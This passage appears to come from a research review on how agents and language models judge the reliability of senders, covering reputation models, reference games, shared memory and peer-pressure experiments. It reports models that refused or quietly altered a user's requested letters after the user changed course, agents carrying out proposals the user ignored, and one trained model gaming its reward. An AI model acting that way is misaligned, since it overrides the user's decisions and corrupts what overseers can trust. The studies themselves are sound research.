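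Huynh also let agents learn the importance W of each source from how close its predictions came to the outcomes. In the test, all the witnesses lied while the referees were honest, and the two groups swapped roles every 60 rounds. W for witnesses rose to nearly 0.9 once they became honest, and agents that learned the weights did better in most dealings than agents with fixed weights. This method also needs changing for right-or-wrong reports, because it measures absolute error, which rewards extreme predictions. For the reviewer who is right 60% of the time, the rule's prediction of +0.6 would score 0.12, while the more accurate prediction of 0.2 would score only 0.04. The Brier score would rank the two predictions correctly.

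A receiver can still use reports from a witness that lies consistently. Taylor and colleagues describe two later systems, BLADE and HABIT, that learn how each witness's ratings relate to the receiver's own. If a witness always reports 0.1 when its real rating is 0.9, the receiver can learn to read its 0.1 as 0.9.

In all these methods, the receiver learns whether a witness was right only by dealing with the partner the witness described. If it believes a false warning and avoids the partner, it never discovers the error, and the warning never counts against the witness. Teacy and colleagues supplied the receiver with a ready-made history for each witness, so this problem did not arise in their experiments. A receiver could reduce the problem by occasionally giving a small job to a partner with bad reports.

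### What a role is good for at the start

A consumer can't use its own dealings, witnesses or references to judge a completely new provider. Huynh suggests that such a provider could join an organisation that guarantees its members' quality, as a car dealer becomes an "authorised dealer", and that consumers could apply a role rule to its members. Huynh left role rules out of the tests of FIRE's separate sources because the rules depend heavily on the application, so the results don't show how much a role helps.

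A receiver can also learn how well a role predicts performance. Taylor and colleagues describe work by Burnett and colleagues on *stereotypes*, in which a receiver learns which visible traits have gone with good performance in past partners. The receiver's prediction for a new partner then shifts the starting point of the beta estimate. The stereotype affects the estimate strongly when the receiver has had few dealings with the partner, and hardly at all once it has had many. Teacy's later model, TRAVOS-C, similarly estimates an unknown agent's trustworthiness from others that share its characteristics, and takes account of how closely their behaviour has matched.

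Both approaches fit the earlier treatment of a title as a set of starting counts. They are also safer than a rule that an owner writes once, because the receiver can learn from its own experience with other holders of the title that the title means nothing.

### From simulated markets to language-model agents

The experiments don't establish whether FIRE or TRAVOS is better, since Huynh compared FIRE with SPORAS, and Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with the beta system. When the receiver has a good record of its own, TRAVOS avoids the need to consult other agents and is less exposed to liars. But it assumes that a partner's behaviour never changes, so a receiver could remain confident in an outdated record. FIRE's recency weighting handles change better, but it never lets the receiver become very confident in any partner.

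In both markets, the researchers chose the probability distributions that determined how providers behaved. Even the providers in Huynh's market that switched from good to bad did so at random, so the results are little help in predicting how a sender would behave if it waited for a large decision before lying. The consumers also saw the outcome of every transaction, whereas the coordinator doesn't see what would have happened when it holds back a release.

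In the simulations, witnesses sent ratings or counts, which the receiver could compare directly with its own. A language-model agent receives sentences. Before it can count anything, it has to decide what each sentence claims and later whether the claim turned out to be true, and it can get either wrong. It may also fail to apply a sensible rule to the record it has, whereas the simulated agents followed their formulas by design.

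## How a shared past changes what a reference means

Before the coordinator can score the unlabelled agent's warning, it has to work out what "the config we fixed on Tuesday" refers to. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how partners come to understand such expressions, mostly with the *repeated reference game*. One player describes an object that has no obvious name, and the other has to pick it out from a set. The pair goes through the same objects several times, so researchers can watch them develop a name for each one.

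### How pairs settle on names

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) had eight pairs of students play a game with twelve tangrams, abstract black figures made from seven simple shapes. A screen separated the players. One player, the director, had the figures in a set order, and the other, the matcher, had to arrange her own copies to match. They could talk as much as they liked, and they played six rounds with a new order each time.

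Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and eight in the last. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and eventually called it "the ice skater". Matchers put only 2% of the figures in the wrong place.

Shared history explains this better than the difficulty of telling the figures apart does. In the first round, directors used about 4.6 fewer words with each successive position, partly because fewer figures remained to confuse the matcher. If only the number of remaining figures mattered, the sixth round should have shown the same decline. Instead, the decline was 0.4 words per position, because by then each figure had a name that worked whichever other figures remained.

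In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs' account, the matcher can accept the director's description, question it or replace it. She can accept it by saying "okay" or by letting the conversation move on. Matchers accepted the director's first description unchanged for 18% of the figures in the first round and 84% in the last.

Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996) called the result a conceptual pact, the partner-specific agreement introduced earlier. Speakers who had needed "the loafer" to tell one shoe from several often kept saying it when only one shoe was in view and "the shoe" would have been enough. They were more likely to go back to "the shoe" with a new partner. Brennan and Clark used these findings to argue against the view that speakers choose whatever words distinguish an object from its present surroundings.

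### Remembering the words or remembering the partner

Metzing and Brennan studied listeners in *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003). Each participant worked with a speaker who was secretly helping the experimenters, and the two settled on names for objects, such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either that speaker or a newcomer asked for the object, using either the old name or a new one such as "the silver pipe". Listeners found the object equally quickly when either speaker used the old name. They were slower to look at the object when the original speaker used a new name than when the newcomer did.

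Some psychologists think ordinary memory explains most of this. They argue that a listener remembers which object "the shiny cylinder" referred to and needs no idea of what the speaker knows or has agreed to. This fits the finding that listeners understood the old name just as fast from a stranger. But it doesn't explain why the speaker mattered when the name was new, since "the silver pipe" was equally unfamiliar from both speakers. Metzing and Brennan conclude that listeners remember the partner along with the name, and expect that partner to keep using it unless she means something different.

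Researchers disagree partly about how early listeners use common ground. Barr et al. (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, write that the first eye-tracking studies suggested listeners start from their own point of view and use common ground only to correct mistakes. Later studies found that common ground affected comprehension from the earliest moments. Brennan and Hanna re-analysed the 2003 data in *Partner-specific adaptation in dialogue* and found that the partner's effect need not come late. Barr et al. still call the question controversial.

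Even an early effect could have a simpler explanation, because the speaker's face or voice might just be another cue that reminds the listener of the old name. A listener who associates names with speakers would be slowed by "the silver pipe" whether or not she had any beliefs about what the speaker had agreed to.

A record of the names each sender uses would help a software agent a great deal in interpreting references. If a coordinator's partner has written "the payment config" for a month and suddenly writes "the checkout settings", the coordinator should suspect that it means a different file. The same words from an agent the coordinator has never met would give no such hint. But the record can mislead the coordinator if an engineer cleared the partner's memory last night, because the partner may have changed the name only because it no longer has the old one. To allow for that, the coordinator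 needs to estimate what its partner still remembers.

### Names that hold for everyone

A receiver that has learned a name from one partner also has to decide whether to expect it from others. In *From partners to populations*, Robert Hawkins and colleagues (2023) address this with a hierarchical model. The receiver estimates what each partner means by an expression and what people in the community generally mean by it. With a stranger, it starts from the general estimate, then relies more on what that partner has meant as it gains experience with them. What it learns from each partner also updates the general estimate.

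Suppose, to simplify, that "the config" can mean either the payment file or the gateway file, and that each agent always uses it the same way. The coordinator thinks it equally likely that the whole company shares one usage and that each agent picked its own at random. One agent then uses "the config" for the payment file. The coordinator now knows what this agent means, and should think it 75% likely that a new agent will also mean the payment file. Twenty more uses by the same agent would not change that figure, because they are not evidence about what other agents mean. If a second agent also means the payment file, the probability for the next agent rises to 83%, and a third raises it to 90%. If the second agent means the gateway file instead, the probability falls to 50%, and the coordinator should ask every new agent which file it means.

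The usefulness of a general meaning, like that of a title, depends on how much partners differ. Here, the difference is in how they use words. A coordinator that pooled usage from all its partners would misread an agent that has an unusual name for something. If it instead kept each partner's usage entirely separate, it would have to relearn the company's ordinary vocabulary from every new agent.

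### Whether language models make such agreements

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on pairs of AI agents. It compared 42 pairs of people with 45 pairs of agents running on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The players saw a board of 20 tangram pieces and swapped roles after each correct guess. The agents kept the whole conversation, including the images, between rounds, so missing memory cannot explain any failure to use their history.

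Human pairs needed about five turns per figure at the start and about two by the middle of the game. Near the end, they used around 30% of the content words they had begun with. The agents took about two turns per figure throughout and still used about 90% of their original content words. People came up with names like "the batman", while an agent would write "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". Turns averaged about 59 tokens for agents and seven for people.

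The agents in a pair did use much the same words, which could be mistaken for a conceptual pact. To test this, Wang and colleagues spliced together rounds from different pairs that had described the same figure at a similar stage of the game. If partners use the same words because of their shared history, the overlap should fall in these artificial pairs. For people it fell sharply, from about one turn in five containing shared vocabulary in real pairs to very few in artificial ones. For the agents, 98% of turns contained shared vocabulary in both. The agents ran on the same model and wrote at length, so they would have used the same words with a stranger.

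The test was a little unfair to the agents. A session ended as soon as one of them leaked the tag that identified a figure, so agent pairs referred to each figure only 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people. Still, people had already shortened their descriptions by the second mention. Wang and colleagues found that the agents' failures came mostly in late rounds, which they connect with a failure to use the accumulated history. But the 45 pairs had 45 failed rounds in total, and the rule for ending a session could have put many of those failures at the end.

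Whether models develop short shared names may depend more on training than on ability. A model has no incentive to keep its descriptions short unless its developers create one. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) used simulated games between a speaker model and a listener model, both of which could see all the earlier rounds. Short shared names appeared when the training rewarded brevity as well as success. Hua and Artzi found in 2024 that models could follow a partner whose messages were getting shorter but did not shorten their own.

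There is less evidence on models paired with people. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* summarizes an experiment that tested all four pairings of human and AI directors and matchers. The models failed to shorten their references, reuse expressions that had worked, or keep track of what the pair had agreed. The framework stores these agreements outside the model, in separate lists of names that are settled, under negotiation and ruled out. Each new description narrows the list of candidates. When tested on recorded descriptions by human directors, the system ranked the right figure first 42% of the time and in its top five 84% of the time. People's first guesses were correct about 77–80% of the time. The system could only take in descriptions, so it couldn't ask a question where a person would have.

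Long descriptions suit agents with unreliable memories. If the unlabelled agent had used a few more tokens to give the file's full path and the value that changed, the coordinator could have found the setting even after a memory wipe. The agents' matching vocabulary is more of a hazard, because a receiver could assume from it that both sides mean the same thing by "the config" when neither has checked.

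### What stored memory loses

In the reference games, players could draw on everything said so far. An agent that works with a partner for months depends on notes, and the software that writes them may record what someone proposed but not whether anyone accepted it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested this with simulated human users. In one example, an assistant offers to turn down cold sales pitches without asking each time. In one version of the history the user agrees, and in the other the user changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second.

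They built 160 such scenarios into histories of 18 sessions spread over several months. An agent got credit for a pair of histories only if it acted in the one where the user had accepted the proposal and asked in the one where the user had ignored it. Tossing a coin each time would earn credit for 25% of the pairs. Across four models and four memory systems, the best result was 23%. Giving the models the complete history didn't help much, with results between 3% and 14%. The memory system MemOS scored 11% here, although with the same model it had scored 75% on a standard test of keeping up with changes in a user's information.

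More memory could even make things worse. Adding the text of the assistant's past proposals to one system's notes raised the share of ignored proposals that the agent carried out from 26% to 53%. In two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals kept in memory were recorded as confirmed information or facts about the user.

The agreement could get lost at several points. With LangMem, 46% of the errors arose when the system wrote its notes. With A-Mem, 55% arose because the system did not retrieve the relevant note. When the model was given the full history, 71% of the errors occurred even though the evidence was there to read. A complete log is therefore not enough unless something makes the agent consult it for the right question.

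Chen and colleagues' remedy is a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the other side accepted it, where it applies and which lines of the dialogue show this. The agent must check the ledger before any action with serious consequences. With the full history, the ledger raised the share of pairs handled correctly from 6% to 56% for DeepSeek's model and from 13% to 49% for Qwen's, so both still got about half the pairs wrong. With LangMem's notes instead, unauthorized actions fell from 30% to 9% and from 44% to 8%.

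The experiments concern permission to act, not names, and the partner was a simulated person. But agents that exchange proposals with each other through the same memory systems have no obvious protection against the same loss, and a name, like a permission, is something one side proposes and the other accepts. Suppose the unlabelled agent suggested on Tuesday that "the config" should mean the gateway file, and the coordinator replied about something else. A note reading "the config = gateway file" would record the suggestion as a pact, even though the coordinator never accepted it.

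Silence makes this hard to get right. Chen and colleagues found that users in a collection of real chatbot conversations ignored 24% of the assistant's proposals and accepted 41% only implicitly. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs treat a listener who lets the conversation continue as having accepted the speaker's description. That rule is sensible for names, because a misunderstanding usually comes to light in the next few turns, but it is poor for permission to send a message or change a payment system, where nobody may notice the misunderstanding until the agent has acted.

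### When history overrides what a partner wants now

An agent can also rely too heavily on its history. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six language models spend ten rounds discussing a simulated executive's decision to remove a senior employee, Alex, with that executive. Depending on the run, he stood by the decision, wavered or came to regret it. He then asked for a letter that went against the direction of the conversation, such as an offer to reinstate Alex. In another scenario, the user discussed taking a company public, decided against it and asked for an email telling the board.

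| Model | Wrote the letter about Alex | Letters with unrequested changes | Wrote the board email as asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 of 26 | 0 of 15 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 of 34 | 7 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 of 44 | 1 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 of 44 | 1 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the email) | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 | 0 of 15 |

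Five of the models also received the requests about Alex without the history, and they wrote all 130 letters, so the history caused the resistance. With it, Claude mostly withheld the letter until the executive explained himself, while Kimi mostly refused outright. In the board scenario, 36 of the 90 replies were emails that announced a pause or delay instead of the user's decision to stay private.

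Yang then tested the effects on 360 people, using an assistant with scripted replies. Participants helped write a letter in support of an investment, later decided to withdraw, and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. When the assistant wrote one, 88% sent it, compared with 75% when it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment and didn't point out the difference. Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 11 still gave cancellation as their final intention. Participants rated the assistant that wrote this letter as no more inclined to question their decision than the one that wrote the cancellation letter.

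Some resistance may be helpful. A person who reverses a considered decision without giving a reason may have made a mistake, and a friend would probably say something. Yang's executive never explained his change of mind, and models might have behaved differently if he had. But a model can raise the point and still write the letter, as GPT-5.5 did in all 45 runs when the executive asked for its opinion afterwards. The whole history was also in the context window, so the study doesn't show whether notes from months ago would have the same effect.

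The user in these tests was entitled to decide, but another agent often isn't. If the unlabelled agent wants something different from last week, the coordinator may have good reason to refuse, but it should still take the message to mean what the agent means now. A pact is temporary, and either partner can renegotiate it. If the agent writes "the config, and I mean the gateway one this time", the coordinator should take that to mean the gateway file, even if "the config" has always meant the payment file. The coordinator keeps a record of past usage to help it work out what the agent means, so it shouldn't use that record to override what the agent says.

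### A shared past the receiver cannot find

Suppose the unlabelled agent adds a line to tonight's warning: "Restore the gateway file before the release, as we agreed on Tuesday." The coordinator searches its record and finds Tuesday's work on a config but no such agreement. The two may have agreed, but the coordinator's software failed to store the agreement. The agent may have made a proposal that the coordinator never accepted, and its memory may have stored the proposal as an agreement, as happened in Hermes and OpenJarvis. The agent may also have made the agreement with a different agent, or it may be lying.

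The words "as we agreed" work more like the label "senior reviewer" than like an appeal to interaction history, because any sender can easily write them, even one that has never dealt with the coordinator. The coordinator has stored nothing to support them, so they have no authority from shared history and are only a new report about the past.

The unlabelled agent's good record gives this report some weight, but perhaps not much, because its eighteen correct reports were about whether software worked. Its accuracy in recalling who agreed to what needs to be tracked separately.

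The missing entry counts more heavily against the claim if the coordinator's record is more complete. Suppose claims like this from the unlabelled agent are true 80% of the time, and the coordinator's record never contains an agreement that wasn't made. If the record contains 95% of real agreements, finding nothing lowers the probability that the claim is true to 17%. If it contains only half, the probability is still 67%. If an engineer cleared the coordinator's memory on Wednesday, finding nothing is no evidence, and the probability stays at 80%. The coordinator can't tell which of these cases applies if it doesn't know how much of its history its software keeps.

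An agent that receives a reference to a past agreement should first search the original messages, since a summary may have dropped the agreement or invented one. If the agent finds no such agreement, it should tell the sender. In an ordinary conversation, carrying on in silence would count as acceptance, and the sender's software might then store the agreement as confirmed by both sides. People often check a shared past before relying on it. In one of Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs' examples, a speaker asks about "the small blue cap we talked about before?" and waits for a "yeah" before giving the instruction.

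The coordinator should also ask an open question, such as what exactly they agreed and in which message. A confused or dishonest sender could simply say yes to "Do you mean the timeout setting?" If the sender can point to a message in a log that neither side can edit, that settles what they agreed. Quoting details from Tuesday shows only that the sender has seen the exchange, and an intruder with access to its notes could quote them too.

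Questions take time, and they can put people off. In Yang's experiment, 61% of participants sent the letter when the assistant merely asked whether they wanted to hear its view, compared with 88% when the assistant simply wrote it. For a trivial request, the coordinator might do better to act on a plausible guess. Restoring a file in a payment system isn't trivial, but the coordinator can avoid relying on what happened on Tuesday. It can drop the words "as we agreed" and treat the request as new, judging whether restoring the file is a good idea and whether it has the authority to do it. If both are true, it can agree now and record the agreement as made tonight.

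Whatever the coordinator decides, its notes should say that the sender claimed an agreement, not that there was one. The prototype in *Private Etymology* enforces a similar rule for shared symbols between a person and an AI system. A language model sorts the evidence in the conversation, but fixed code decides whether to update the stored meaning, so the AI's proposal can't become an established symbol by itself. The coordinator also shouldn't mark the claim as false unless it has good reason to think its record of Tuesday is complete. If the agreement turns up in a log next week, the coordinator made the error and should lower its estimate of how much its record captures.

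## Experiments on whether language models find the reliable source from its record

The coordinator's record favours the unlabelled agent, but the coordinator is a language model and may not use that record. Researchers use quizzes to test whether models use such records. A model reads earlier questions with the answers its *peers* (other agents) gave, then sees the peers' answers to a new question before answering it. The researchers control what each peer says, so they can tell what the model based its answer on.

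### A quiz with invented histories

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, built a test of this kind called KAIROS, with about 3,000 questions on reasoning, general knowledge, common sense and creative problem-solving. They first asked the model each question without peers and recorded its answer. Then they asked again after showing it an invented history of earlier rounds and the peers' current answers. Some peers repeated the model's original answer, and some contradicted it with a plausible wrong one. Others gave the correct answer if the model had been wrong, and an implausible wrong answer if it had been right.

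Two measures describe how the peers affected the model's answers. *Correction* (which the paper calls "utility") is the share of its wrong answers that the model corrected after hearing from them. *Resistance* is the share of its correct answers that it kept. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right alone and keeps 70% of those answers. It loses 18, so it has to correct 18 of its 40 errors, or 45%, to break even. The models mostly lost more correct answers than they gained.

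Song and colleagues also varied what they call the peers' trust level, from 0% to 100%. The results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, show its effect:

| What the peers did | Measure | Trust level 0% | Trust level 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the model's correct answer | Resistance | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Gave a plausible wrong answer | Resistance | 67.5% | 54.0% |
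| Gave an implausible wrong answer | Resistance | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Gave the correct answer | Correction | 67.1% | 72.5% |
| Repeated the model's wrong answer | Correction | 9.2% | 2.9% |

The history influenced the model and did more harm than good. Trusted peers raised the model's correction rate by about five points when they were right, but lowered its resistance by 13 to 22 points when they were wrong. At full trust, the model gave up nearly half its correct answers even when the peers' alternative was implausible.

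However, "trust level" here means how often the peers had agreed with the model under test, not how often they had been correct. A peer that had shared all the model's mistakes would score 100%. *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, the 2026 version of the work, uses the more accurate term "rapport". Past agreement is still some evidence of accuracy. If a model is right 60% of the time, a peer that always agreed with it was also right 60% of the time, and one that never agreed was right at most 40% of the time. But a high agreement rate doesn't show that a peer knows more than the model, and a receiver that raises its trust whenever a sender agrees with it can entrench its own errors.

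The models also had no chance to use history well. Song and colleagues chose each peer's current behaviour at random, regardless of its past, and gave all the peers in a question the same trust level, so there was no reliable peer to find. KAIROS therefore measures how much a friendly history sways a model, and a model that ignored the history would have done just as well.

Training had mixed effects on how the models treated their peers. When Song and colleagues trained models to reproduce the correct answers, Llama 3.2-3B's correction rate when its peers were right rose from 44.1% to 94.5%. But across the models, this training lowered resistance by about 16 points, which suggests that they had partly learned to copy. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, worked better. Its best version averaged 65.6% alone and 60.7% with peers, so the peers still worsened results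 overall. The 2026 version of the paper adds that larger models withstand social pressure better than small ones.

### Swapping the reliable and the unreliable peer

In the simplest experiment in *Epistemic Context Learning*, one peer is right in all five earlier rounds and on the new question, while another is wrong every time. A model that worked out which peer was reliable could score 100% by copying its answer.

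The researchers trained two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, on this task with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems. After training, models that saw only the peers' answers scored between 43% and 76%, far below what the record made possible. Models that also saw the peers' reasoning on the new question scored 84% to 87%.

To test whether the record had contributed to these scores, the researchers kept the history the same but swapped the peers' behaviour on the new question, so that the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the other gave the right one. A model that relied on the record should have got almost everything wrong. Yet Qwen's accuracy in mathematics, with the reasoning visible, fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. (The published percentages fit a test set of 37 or 74 problems, so this is a difference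 of two or four problems.) In programming, its accuracy rose from 86.5% to 89.2%.

The fall in accuracy after the swap gives an estimate of how often the models used the record. Suppose a model copies the peer with the good record on some share of the questions and judges the remaining answers by their content, equally well before and after the swap. It gets all the copied answers right before the swap and wrong after it, so the fall in its accuracy equals that share. By this estimate, the models used the record on at most about 5% of questions when they could read the peers' reasoning, and on at most about 11% when they couldn't.

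The models were still influenced by their peers. When both peers gave wrong answers, Qwen's accuracy in mathematics fell to 48.7% with the reasoning visible and to 5.4% without it, compared with 64.9% for the same model trained without peers. Qwen had learned to trust its peers' current answers over its own knowledge, without learning which peer to believe.

This seems to conflict with KAIROS, where the history had a large effect. One likely reason is that the two tests present the history differently. KAIROS shows the model its own earlier answers next to its peers', so it can see who agreed with it. The histories in *Epistemic Context Learning* show only the questions and the peers' answers. In one, the question is when spring begins in the United States, and four peers answer 1 April, 21 April, 21 May and 21 March. The history does not mark 21 March as correct, so the model has to answer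 the question itself before it can tell which peer was right.

A receiver can still identify a reliable peer this way. If it gets 60% of the old questions right, it will agree with a perfectly reliable peer in about 60% of rounds, and much less often with peers that are always wrong, because there are many possible wrong answers. The reliable peer's answers can then help with questions the receiver can't solve alone. But the receiver gets no outcome feedback and infers correctness from agreement with its own answers, so the method gets weaker as the old questions get harder.

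### Profiling the peers before seeing the question

*Epistemic Context Learning* divides the work into two stages. In the first, the model receives only the history and writes a profile of the peers, for instance that Tom got five out of five right and John none. In the second, it receives the profile, the new question and the new answers, but not the original history. Because the model writes the profile before it receives the new answers, a persuasive answer can't affect its assessment of who has been reliable.

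Dividing the task helped even without training. When Llama saw only the peers' answers, it raised accuracy on the programming problems from 37.8% to 63.5%. The researchers then trained Qwen with an extra reward for naming the reliable peer at the end of the first stage. When Qwen saw only the peers' answers, its accuracy in mathematics was 73.0% with ordinary training, 75.7% with two stages, and 81.1% with two stages and the extra reward. When the peers' reasoning was visible, the version trained with the extra reward solved every problem in both subjects.

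The same extra reward lowered accuracy when the model saw the history and the new answers together instead of in two stages. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to 62.2% in mathematics and from 75.7% to 55.4% in programming. According to the researchers, the model found ways to guess the reliable peer from the new answers, so it earned the reward without studying the history.

In the main experiments, the model had four peers and five earlier rounds. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In the "natural" version, one peer was Gemini 3 Flash, a strong Google model, and the other three were much weaker models. In the "adversarial" version, the researchers told a single model to play all four peers, arguing persuasively for the right answer as one of them and for wrong answers as the other three.

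The table gives results for the adversarial version of MMLU-Pro, where the models saw the peers' answers but not their arguments. In the last column, the peer with the perfect record gives a wrong answer.

| Model | Alone | With peers, no history | With profiles | With profiles, trusted peer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1% | 71.1% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
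| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |

Profiles helped all five models, and some of the gains were large. Qwen 3-4B with profiles beat Qwen 3-30B without them, 85.6% to 75.6%. The larger models, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, named the reliable peer at least 93% of the time on MMLU-Pro and at least 85% of the time on GPQA. The two small Qwen models did so 82% to 99% of the time on MMLU-Pro but only 40% to 53% of the time on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. One would expect this pattern if models identify the reliable peer by answering the old questions themselves.

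The test sets are small, with 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA, so one question changes a score by 1.1 or 2.5 percentage points, respectively. In the natural version of MMLU-Pro, using profiles changed the larger models' scores by at most five questions in either direction, which is weak evidence of any benefit. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse with profiles when it received only answers. The researchers suggest that the Gemini models gained little because the strong peer, another Gemini model, had much the same knowledge.

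The adversarial version also makes the reliable peer unusually easy to find, because one peer has always been right and the other three have always been wrong. Even with only two earlier rounds, DeepSeek V3.2 did better with profiles (88.9%) than without them (83.3%). Real senders differ much less in reliability, and no model in these experiments had to distinguish a reliability of 0.9 from one of 0.7, which typically takes about 26 checked reports. The models also never faced a group with no reliable peer, although the first stage of one version requires them to pick the most trustworthy peer regardless.

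### When the trusted peer is wrong

Gemini 3 Flash's score fell by 50 percentage points, or 45 of the 90 questions, when its trusted peer gave a wrong answer. The drop is far too large to be chance, and it is the best evidence that the method works as intended. The small models hardly changed in the earlier swap test because they weren't using the record. By the same estimate as before, Gemini used it on about half the questions.

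Gemini would have scored 85.6% with no peers, so trusting a single peer that started giving wrong answers made it miss many questions it could have got right. On GPQA, with the version that names the most reliable peer, its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 35.0%.

The figures allow a rough estimate of how reliable a trusted peer must be for the profiles to improve accuracy. If the peer is right on a share q of the questions, Gemini's accuracy with profiles should be about 46.7% + 50q percentage points, which exceeds the 84.4% it scores without history only if q is above 0.75. For DeepSeek V3.2, the threshold is about 0.78. In the counting model, five correct answers out of five give a reliability of 0.86. The record therefore justifies using the profile, but not treating the peer as almost infallible. A receiver might rely on the peer less heavily if it wrote "5 out of 5, reliability about 0.86"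 in its profile.

GPT-5-mini lost only 4.5 points in the same test, though it was less accurate than Gemini 3 Flash when working alone. Resistance to a trusted peer's mistake therefore depends on more than general ability. GPT-5-mini also gained only 1.2 points from the profiles, which suggests that it lost little mainly because it made little use of them.

The researchers had each model work out its own answer before combining its peers' answers. In a test on GPQA where every peer was wrong, this raised Gemini's accuracy from 35.0% to 55.0% and DeepSeek's from 45.0% to 65.0%, without lowering their scores in the ordinary version. But Gemini scored 90.0% on the same questions when it worked alone. With peers, it often preferred the answer of one that had been right five times over its own.

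### A memory that learns from outcomes

KAIROS and *Epistemic Context Learning* both give the model a finished history. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) instead describes a memory that a system updates after each question, once it learns which peers were right. A central model receives the peers' answers and must select one. The memory keeps a separate matrix (a table of numbers) for each peer.

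To record what kind of question a peer was good at, the system turns every question into a list of numbers φ, which works like an arrow of length 1. Similar questions have arrows that point in similar directions. After each question, the system updates the peer's matrix M by the rule

M ← γM + ηcφφᵀ,

where c is +1 if the peer was right and −1 if it was wrong, η sets how much one result counts, and γ is the forgetting factor. When a new question arrives, the peer's score is φᵀMφ. Working through the rule shows that this score is a sum over all past questions. Each adds η for a right answer or subtracts η for a wrong one, multiplied by γ for every question since then, and by the squared similarity between the old question's arrow and the new one's.

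Suppose γ is 0.9 and η is 1. A peer was wrong on the latest question, which has a squared similarity of 0.1 to the new one, and right on the question before, which has a squared similarity of 0.9. Its score is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.71. The mistake is more recent but lowers the score only slightly, because it concerned a different kind of problem. The rule thus combines forgetting with separate records for separate tasks, and evidence from old questions can count toward a new kind of question that resembles them.

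Apart from the gradual forgetting, no single result can change the score by more than η. This protects against noise, as Feng and colleagues say, but like the counting model, it treats a deliberate lie about a large decision as an ordinary mistake. The score is also a sum rather than an average. Without forgetting, a peer with 12 right and 8 wrong answers to similar questions scores 4, while a newcomer with two right answers scores 2. This didn't matter in the experiments, where every peer answered every question, but it would disadvantage newcomers elsewhere.

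A second matrix records which peers tend to succeed and fail together. For each question, the system subtracts the group's average result from each peer's result, then multiplies the differences for each pair to update the link between them. If two peers are wrong and the third is right, the results are −1, −1 and +1, with an average of −1/3, so the differences are −2/3, −2/3 and 4/3. The link between the two that failed rises by 4/9 of the update size, and each one's link to the successful peer falls by 8/9 of it. When the system later judges one of the linked peers likely to be wrong, it lowers its estimate for the other.

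The second matrix misses errors that all the peers make together. In that case, every difference is zero and the links receive no new evidence, even though these shared errors are the most misleading.

The main test used 2,685 problems in mathematics, question answering and programming, with three peers that had different strengths. To imitate a change in reliability, Feng and colleagues took problems where the usually strongest peer was right and another was wrong, and swapped the two answers but kept the peers' names in place. When they did this for 90% of the eligible problems, the smallest central model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 46.22% without the memory and 71.10% with it. After the swaps, the peer called Gemma was right only 36% of the time. The central model chose it 1,830 times without the memory and 81 times with it.

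Much simpler methods do as well on this test. After the swaps, the peer Qwen-Coder was right on 75.79% of the problems, so always choosing it would have beaten the memory's 71.10%. Feng and colleagues also tested the ordinary counting model with one record per peer and a forgetting factor of 0.9. It scored 75.23%, more than Σ-Mem did with three of the five central models. Separate task records had an advantage when there were no swaps and each peer kept its own speciality. In that test, the simple counts scored 51.43%, compared with 63.87% to 72.77% for Σ-Mem.

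When the evidence was mixed, with half the eligible problems swapped, four of the five central models scored two to four points lower with the memory than without it. Feng and colleagues argue that this isn't a failure, since the memory accurately recorded an ambiguous history. But a receiver should rely less on an ambiguous record, and a measure of certainty like Wang and Singh's would help it do so. Feng and colleagues leave this adjustment to future work.

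Σ-Mem also depends on feedback. In another test, the researchers used 17,403 questions of kinds they had not trained the system on, and revealed the correct results for between 5% and 100% of them. Accuracy rose with the share revealed. The results came from an answer key and covered every peer, including those whose answers the system had not chosen. An agent that sends a job to only one peer would not learn how the others would have done.

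### Judging the message instead of the sender

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs no history. It checks each message for six faults: false facts, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, lack of clarity and poor writing. The idea is that a model's internal activity differs when it reads a faulty message, even if the model wouldn't call the message faulty when asked.

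The method uses *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier parts of a text as it processes the next part. A model has many attention components, called heads. He and colleagues measured how strongly each head of Llama 3.1-8B attended to a message, using more than 20,000 examples, most of which had exactly one of the six faults. They then trained a simple statistical classifier for each fault. If any classifier's score passes its threshold, the system blocks the message. For doubtful facts, it queries another model with access to Google Search.

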